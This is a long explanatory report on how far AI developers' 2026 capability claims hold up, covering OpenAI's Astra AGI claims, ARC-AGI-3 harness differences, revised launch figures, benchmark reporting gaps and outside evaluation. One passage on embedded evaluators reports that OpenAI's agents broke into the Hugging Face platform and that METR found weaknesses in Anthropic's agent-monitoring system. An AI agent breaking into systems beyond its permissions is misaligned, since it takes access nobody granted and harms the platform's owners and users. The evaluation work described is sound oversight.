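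Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said "we're into the AGI era now", but thought the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. He said he had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it hadn't happened that way.

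Headlines reasonably attributed the claim to OpenAI, since Brockman, its president, made it at the company's own press briefing. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, had just played the idea down. Information Age reports that he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, in an episode that Sources' *Trailer* announced for 1 September. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring it would have no significance. He and Brockman seem to disagree more about whether the term is useful than about what the models can do.

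NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the claim without qualification, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". In the same post, Huang said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 NVIDIA chips and that 400,000 more would come online next.

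Huang had already said in March that AGI was here. Fortune (2026) reported that he was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, whose test was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. But on an earnings call for the quarter ending in August, Huang called the milestone senseless, according to TechSpot.

NVIDIA and OpenAI both had money at stake. NVIDIA sells OpenAI its chips and invested $30 billion in the company in February, The Next Web reports. OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Investors were indifferent to Huang's claim, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). The companies' financial interests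 don't make the claim false, but they are a good reason to judge it on the evidence rather than on who made it.

### The case from computer use

Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman thought computer use could mark the start of the AGI era. In the Stratechery interview, he explained why it matters. Until recently, an agent could work with a piece of software only if someone had written a connector, code that links the two, and much software has no way to attach one. A model that reads the screen and works the mouse and keyboard can in principle use any software that a person can, so this one ability makes it possible for agents to do much more office work.

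That is a sensible argument about breadth. OpenAI's own figures suggest steady improvement rather than a threshold:

| Benchmark | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model | Best Anthropic model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (tasks on a computer, with partial credit) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

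Astra was also faster, taking roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld task in simulations, compared with 75 for Sol. But its lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on that benchmark was only 2.4 points. If Astra's computer use qualified it as AGI, Opus 5 was already very close to qualifying. On AutomationBench, where Astra improved the most, it still scored well under 50%.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, each action returns only a text version of the screen and the level number. The model has to find out what the controls do, infer the rules, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. It receives neither its score nor an explanation of how scoring works.

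To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, and a model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that median. If the median were 40, a model that solved the level in 80 actions would score lower than one that solved it in 40.

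A typical person therefore scores below 100%. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, but they do lower the average human score, which OpenAI estimated at 48%. Astra scored far higher than that. But the baseline comes from ordinary players, so a model that beats their median hasn't necessarily matched a good player.

ARC Prize describes Astra as surpassing human parity because it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. That result and the 99.9% come from different runs, but OpenAI's post gives both without mentioning this.

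### What the two harnesses test

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It discards the model's private reasoning after each move, so only the visible notes the model keeps carry over to the next one. One of Astra's notes recorded the turn number and the player's position, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west.

The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and summarises old messages instead of dropping them. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort and published the cost of each run, rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

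| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

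Effort matters a lot in the standard harness but hardly at all in the adapter. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level, because a model that retains its earlier work doesn't have to repeat it. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

The bottom row is odd because the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even with reasoning set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve. ARC Prize doesn't explain the gain, but most of it may come from the way the adapter keeps the record of play.

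ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model plays with the memory features its developer designed for it. The adapter score matters more to a company deciding whether to use Astra, and arguably to anyone comparing Astra with people, since human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should also be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra fell well short.

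Using the same interface for every model can be unfair, because a developer may have trained its model to rely on features the interface leaves out. OpenAI had complained about this in July. In response, François Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He conceded that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. The adapter is legitimate by that rule because it uses documented features open to any developer.

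A better harness can help other models just as much. One built by NVIDIA took Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

### Why 99.9% and 7.8% are not comparable

OpenAI's results table lists Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings. Sol's score came from the standard harness, but the footnote doesn't mention this, so a reader could easily attribute the whole difference to the new model.

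OpenAI knew that the harness mattered. In its July post about those same two settings, two employees argued that Sol's 7.8% reflected the test's design more than the model's ability, and recommended comparing models with reasoning retained. Five weeks later, the launch post compared that 7.8% with the score of a model that had its reasoning retained.

In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% on the same set of games, which ARC Prize keeps largely private. This like-for-like comparison still shows an eightfold increase. There is no equally good comparison for the adapter, because Sol's 38.3% with retained reasoning was on the public games. Those seem to be easier, since Sol scored 13.3% on them in the standard harness. If the two settings had helped as much on the other games, Sol would have scored about 22% there. This is only a rough guess, but it suggests that Astra's improvement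 was large in either harness and that OpenAI's table exaggerated it.

The Next Web admitted that it had repeated the mismatched comparison. Its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness, and its follow-up had described human parity on the same basis. Another of its articles, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, had presented human parity as "third-party verification of a genuine jump". This was partly right, because ARC Prize did run the tests, but readers had no way to know that the result depended on the adapter.

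The correction is itself wrong to say that OpenAI declared the AGI era "on the strength of a 99.9% score". Brockman gave computer use as his reason for an AGI era, though he also promoted the score, posting on X that the benchmark was "now saturated".

### The figures that changed after publication

OpenAI also changed the numbers in its launch post. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. OpenAI published it shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it and put it back up with the new numbers later that afternoon. OpenAI first blamed a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage. It finally said that it could not disclose the reason, but that it had nothing to do with the benchmarks.

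| Figure | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | Copies from about 5:20 p.m. | When Fortune reported, 4 September | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol on FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Sol on recent software flaws (ExploitBench) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

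OpenAI has since restored all five figures. The changes had made Astra look better at mathematics relative to Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and halved Astra's apparent hallucination rate. The ExploitBench change, however, made Astra look worse by comparison, because it doubled the score of the model Astra was replacing.

Other edits stayed, including ones that raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health benchmark by between one and two points and Astra's score on a coding benchmark by 0.2 points. A draft that OpenAI had sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, its score at maximum effort with the adapter. The published post used the 99.9% from the run at high effort. This change was probably innocent, because OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort level.

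OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. This explains the small changes better than the large ones, such as the drop of almost ten points in Fable 5.1's score. Most of the FrontierMath scores in the post are consistent with a test of about 41 problems, so the drop may amount to only four problems, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI replaced the figure twice and then went back to the first one.

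OpenAI also changed its explanation of the ExploitBench score. It told Fortune that it might change the score back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy for Sol. The later copy gives 5.5%, but a footnote there attributes it to the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which real customers would not face.

Outside experts disagreed about how much to infer from the changes. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the best score. They also criticised the system card, the technical document that OpenAI publishes with a model, for omitting even the number of questions in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark work at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because the settings behind a score often change in the last days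 before a launch. He suggested that companies say what has changed whenever they revise a number. That would have prevented most of the suspicion here, since readers could not tell whether OpenAI had corrected a mistake or chosen more flattering conditions.

### Less impressive results from Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. OpenAI included the results in its own post. Astra scored 61.2, almost the same as Sol's 60.9 and below Fable 5.1's 65.7. On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, Astra scored 67.0 and Claude Opus 5 scored 68.1.

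According to The Next Web, Astra's hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge was 51%, down from Sol's 92%. Astra also did better than Sol on long pieces of knowledge work, but worse on customer support for a bank, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. It cost 75% more per task at maximum effort.

Astra also did worse on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic value. This is some evidence against the AGI claim, because OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. One benchmark cannot settle whether a model outperforms people at most such work, and an average can hide a large improvement in a few areas. But if Astra had reached general intelligence and its predecessor had not, it would probably have gained more than 0.3 points on a broad index. Artificial Analysis replaced the index the next day with a version that has harder tasks and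 more private questions, so the 61.2 score cannot be compared with newer ones.

### Why ARC Prize called it a step change but not AGI

ARC Prize described Astra as "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, mainly because of how efficiently Astra learned. ARC Prize had earlier predicted that models would need more actions than people. That still holds for systems that try everything, but ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

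ARC Prize had said from the beginning that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its refusal to call Astra AGI was consistent with its earlier position. The benchmark is meant to expose gaps between AI and people, and a model that closes all the gaps one test exposes can still have others. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The organisation is considering how its next benchmarks could test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself, neither of which a closed puzzle game can show.

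On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests of general intelligence proposed over the decades. These include Turing's imitation game, a test in which a robot must make coffee, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the abilities these tests cover. For the imitation game, and for a test of whether a machine can create something its designers cannot explain, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work, since the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced that week came from a stronger internal model.

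One test on the list comes from Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who set ten very different tasks and would count eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited it in his reply to Huang, whom he accused of offering "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's statement sounded more like marketing than measurement. But it objects that several of the ten tasks demand something closer to superintelligence, and it accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts, which is a fair complaint about any test that most people would fail.

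Walsh proposed a much easier standard, telling Information Age he was sure there are trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doubts that any score could settle the matter while the definition of AGI is unstable. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. The two harnesses show why the choice of tools matters.

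### From below 1% to a perfect score

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, as Willison notes, and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, one had reached 100%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at the benchmark's release | Below 1% | Standard |
| Before July | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
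| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | Not stated |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.4% | Not stated |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
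| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not stated |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that a result may come from either harness, but the organization's summary table lists one score per model without identifying the harness. The table's 99.95% for GPT-6 is the adapter result, so the near-perfect scores of October and November probably come from adapters too. If so, they show that Google and Anthropic caught up with Astra's better result within about two months, but not that any model has solved the games in the standard harness, as ARC Prize expects an AGI to do.

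Smaller and cheaper models remained far behind the leaders. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in October. The harness isn't labeled, so it's impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

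## How much of the evidence on capabilities comes only from the developers?

Developers are the only source for a small share of the test results in public databases, but they are the only source for most of the scores published when a leading model launches. Outside testers have produced far more results than developers, though they rarely repeat one another's work. When outside testers repeat a developer's test, they usually get a similar or slightly lower score.

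### Who reports the scores

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited a database of public results collected from leaderboards, developers' reports and researchers' contributions. On 4 June 2026, the database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. These covered 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, such as GPT-5 on a particular mathematics test. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a score.

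That party is often someone other than the developer. The developer was the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks (which test models on tasks that take many steps), 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. OpenAI reported 27 of the 213 results for GPT-5, and outsiders reported the other 186. The 98.2% figure therefore shows that few people check a score, rather than that companies evaluate their own models.

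About 900 pairs had scores from more than one party. In 7.2% of these, the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. However, several organisations had reported the same measurement for the same model in only 181 cases, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the difference exceeded the threshold. The 7.2% figure probably includes pairs with no comparable scores as if they agreed. The 51.9% figure is a better guide to how often scores differ when two organisations measure the same thing, although 181 cases is a small sample.

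Some of the disagreement may come from the database itself. Its software matches different names for the same benchmark across sources, and it was right for only 77.4% of a sample. One of the largest gaps is for Llama 3.2 on the MMLU-Pro exam, where one organisation reported 20.9% and another 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different sizes.

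Missing settings make such cases hard to resolve. Of the results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls randomness, from 93.9%. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them. Some settings may have appeared in the original documents but been left out of the database, but a reader can't repeat the test from the database alone.

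### What the database leaves out

The database contains only what volunteers contributed and what software could collect, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the missing results probably differ from the rest. For example, they list FrontierMath as a benchmark on which only OpenAI had reported a score for GPT-5. But Epoch AI runs FrontierMath itself and publishes scores for leading models, so the database may have missed a score from Epoch.

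It also gives obscure and famous models equal weight. Most of the 5,816 models never appeared in a headline, and a leaderboard may have tested each of them once. Well-known models get much more attention. For example, nineteen organisations had reported results for GPT-5. On MMLU-Pro, 41.4% of the 401 models had scores from at least two organisations.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) says that developers report most scores for leading models themselves and that independent checks follow weeks to months later. The paper states this as background and does not measure it. If it is right, someone who reads about a model on the day it comes out must rely mostly on the developer's own scores.

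Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, measured something close to this share in a random sample of 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download. Only eight included any evaluation by a third party. In 22 reports, developers copied at least some of their competitors' scores from other documents, where the test conditions may have been different. They reran the competing models under the same conditions as their own in only eight reports. Two language models read the reports and a third settled their disagreements, but no human has yet checked the results. The sample also leaves out closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

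A launch announcement can include outside evidence, as OpenAI's did for Astra, but the company still decides which scores to put in its main table.

Developers disclose much less about subjects that don't help to sell a model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 launch reports and 248 later sources for evidence on bias, privacy, environmental impact and similar matters. Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, while outsiders covered bias and harmful content in more depth. In interviews, developers said such disclosures get low priority unless they help customers adopt a product or the law requires them. Outsiders cannot fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its training data came from or what training cost.

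### Do developers report higher scores than outsiders?

Epoch AI compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight companies.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
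| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 48.6% (from another tester) | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. The Mistral comparison should not count, because Mistral published no score and Epoch AI used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed. The developer's score was higher for six of the other seven models. Across all seven, developers' scores were 1.1 points higher on average, which is small enough to be chance. But the test could not have detected small exaggerations, because a gap had to reach about four to six points, depending on the model, to be significant.

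The comparison also covers only one benchmark and one model per company. Elsewhere, Epoch AI describes a less reassuring result on the same questions. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's own tests averaged 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different test settings, but could not identify which ones because developers often don't publish them.

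A broader comparison, SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), found a larger difference. The project, by Sam Donahue, a fellow in an AI safety research programme, matched 194 pairs of developers' and independent scores across 15 benchmarks. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies.

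The project's methods leave room for doubt. It used language models to match the names of models and benchmarks and to help judge whether the test conditions were comparable. SPAR's *How We Built This* mentions an audit that found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning models. It describes a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average, which cannot be right if the average is 5.0. *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) also gives the average as 5.0, so the 0.2-point example is probably the mistake.

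Even a real gap of five points would not show that developers make up results, because standard settings can produce a lower score than settings that suit the model, as with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Developers' figures can also be lower than independent ones. Reuel and colleagues found scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% on LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' own figures, to 98.9% from the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

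### Settings and repeated attempts

An accurate score can still give the wrong impression. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* points out that companies can exaggerate without meaning to deceive, because a model's performance is hard to measure. It advises taking large gaps between models seriously, but remembering that differences in method can outweigh small gaps.

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that testers make choices at every stage that can change the result, including what answer format they require. In Epoch AI's tests, the model Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The model often did not give its answer in the required format, and the scoring program gave it no credit.

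The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose that a model's attempts at a problem are independent. A tester who allows five attempts can count the problem as solved if any of them is right, or only if most of them are:

| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one of five is right | At least three of five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% |

All of these figures accurately describe the same model. The "at least one" figure is relevant when a computer can check the answers and discard the wrong ones, as with a mathematical proof. It misleads a user who asks once and can't tell whether the answer is right.

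OpenAI's o3 is an example of how much a model's score can depend on test conditions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. When Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored only about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better harness or a different set of problems. OpenAI replied that it had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score, obtained with less computing power, that roughly matched Epoch AI's. The 25% figure was therefore not false, but OpenAI obtained it with a system that customers could not use.

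### Private versions and selective publication

In April 2025, Meta announced that its open model Llama 4 Maverick ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta disclosed in small print that it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was not the version it released. The released model later ranked 32nd. The leaderboard's organisers said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules.

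*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the leaderboard before the launch, and that some large companies could test many versions and publish only the best result. The organisers replied that any developer could test models before release and that their policy was public. The paper acknowledges that the problems may have arisen as design choices and concessions to large companies accumulated.

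Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if nobody does anything else wrong. Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and chance variation in the votes typically shifts each rating up or down by 10 points (the standard deviation). The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average. A company that tests only one version doesn't get this advantage.

A company can also leave out whole benchmarks or publish no technical report. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), which relies on published scores, acknowledges that organisations without such reports are underrepresented or absent in its comparison, however capable their models are. Readers can't tell from a missing score whether the model did badly or the company never ran the test.

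If companies often hid poor results or trained for particular tests, their models should look better on benchmarks for which they publish scores than on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for this pattern in 19 benchmarks created since 2024. Models did look slightly more capable on the nine that leading companies had reported, by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test was crude, because a benchmark counted as reported if any of eight companies had ever published a score on it. The result is weak evidence against these practices being widespread, and it cannot rule them out in a particular launch.

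### Contamination

Outside testers can catch a flattering choice of settings by rerunning a test, but this does not reveal contamination. If the questions were in a model's training data, it will get the same inflated score no matter who runs the test. Epoch AI's GPQA scores agree with the developers', but this does not show that the scores are free of contamination, because the questions have been public since 2023 and could have been in training data.

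*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that contamination can make a score reflect memory more than ability. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites audits that found more than 45% overlap between training text and some question-answering benchmarks. It also cites a test in which researchers hid an answer option from MMLU questions and GPT-4 reproduced it 57% of the time. These results concern older models, and overlap does not show how much contamination raised a score. The paper also repeats an allegation that reworded test questions boosted Llama 4's results. Meta denied training on test sets.

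Keeping the questions private is a better safeguard, provided that the developer hasn't seen them.

### A correct score with the wrong comparison

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which OpenAI released when it launched GPT-4, gave the model's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, as 298 out of 400. OpenAI estimated that this was around the 90th percentile of test-takers, and the percentile became more famous than the score.

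Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argued that the estimate depended on an unusually weak comparison group. A score of 298 is close to the 90th percentile among people who take the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them are there because they failed in July, and they score much lower than test-takers in general. Other groups give very different results:

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | Percentile on the essays |
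|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th | Not given |
| July test-takers | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The last row is the most relevant to whether GPT-4 could match a practising lawyer, and it shows a poor essay result. But the figures for first-time test-takers and people who passed depend on statistical assumptions, because the official data don't give those percentiles directly. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject Martínez's conclusion. The dispute is about the people GPT-4 was compared with, so it didn't require rerunning the model.

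### Who pays the testers

OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a benchmark that was meant to be hard to contaminate because mathematicians wrote new problems for it and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them private. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI and Epoch AI agreed to keep their partnership quiet until o3 launched, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the benchmark.

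After the arrangement became public, Epoch AI said it should have been more open, especially with the mathematicians. It confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and said it was holding back a separate set to check OpenAI's results. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch AI later published the much lower score for o3, even though OpenAI had funded the test. But outsiders had to judge the original claim without knowing who had paid for the test.

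Epoch AI says it now funds its benchmarking mostly through grants and donations, along with some commissioned work. Experts can also have personal conflicts of interest, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many own shares in leading AI companies. It recommends that nobody lead an audit of a company in which they hold shares, and that other team members disclose theirs. AEF-1, an early set of standards for AI evaluators, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

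Even with disclosure, an evaluator still depends on a customer that can hire a competitor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) therefore examines ways to prevent companies from choosing the evaluators they pay for, by collecting the money in a fund that someone else distributes.

### Who gets access, and who can publish

Developers can exert influence through access as well as money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that they decide who may examine their models and in what form. Researchers who look for faults risk losing their access or facing legal threats, so some have called for legal protection. An outsider who can only send questions to a finished model also can't see how the company trained it or which results it chose not to publish.

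Leading companies began to give outside evaluators more access in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials in which evaluators worked inside a company. The chief executives of both companies then promised to continue. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are the sources for the October and November arrangements in the table.

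| Date in 2026 | Company | Evaluators | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One person from METR | Three weeks testing part of the system that monitors its AI agents |
| July and August | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site, investigating how its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face |
| October | Anthropic | Six people from METR | Similar to an employee's |
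| November | OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | Embedded, each within an agreed scope |

METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring during the March trial. The investigation at OpenAI was more constrained. The evaluators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

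Under the newer agreements, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish at least every three months, keep editorial control, and say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Readers can't judge the importance of redacted material themselves.

Evaluators learn more under these arrangements, but they are not fully independent, because the companies choose whom to admit. The arrangements also focus on safety, such as whether a company can detect misbehaviour by its own agents. They could help settle a dispute about a capability score only if the company also let the evaluators examine its testing.

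### What state laws require

Three American states have passed laws regulating developers of leading AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It will require them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

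Illinois goes further with SB 315, under which a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks, and must hire an outsider every year to audit its compliance, as Charnock and colleagues explain. The audit covers safety obligations, not the accuracy of benchmark scores, so a company could pass without anyone repeating the tests in its launch announcement. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the audits begin in 2028.

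## Which company claims have held up when outsiders checked them?

The mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 have held up best, because anyone with a powerful enough computer could check the proofs. An earlier claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems was refuted as soon as an expert in the subject read it. Claims that AI makes people more productive are much harder to test, and the people using the tools turned out to be poor judges of whether the tools helped.

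### Ten "unsolved" problems with published answers

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten of them that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

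Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which others had already solved the problems. Weil deleted his post.

Sellke described the work accurately, but Weil's description of it was false. Finding a forgotten answer in decades of papers is a useful skill, but Weil claimed a different one. Bloom maintained the list, so he could correct Weil quickly.

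Seven months later, in May 2026, an OpenAI model did settle a well-known Erdős problem. It disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, noted that the model had used some highly non-trivial mathematics by people, but thought no person deserved credit for the solution itself.

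### Three proofs from 2026

Larger results followed in the autumn. The table compares three of them with the Erdős claim.

| Claim | Who announced it | System | What people contributed | What checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Erdős problems, October 2025 | OpenAI staff | GPT-5 | The solutions | The keeper of the list |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | OpenAI | About 10,000 agents on an unreleased model | Choice of problem and direction of the agents | Lean |
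| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October 2026 | OpenAI, and Anthropic separately | OpenAI's AI; an internal Claude model | Nothing towards Claude's core algorithm, according to Anthropic | Lean, then simpler proofs |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic | Claude | Months of expert guidance | Lean, with several separate checkers |

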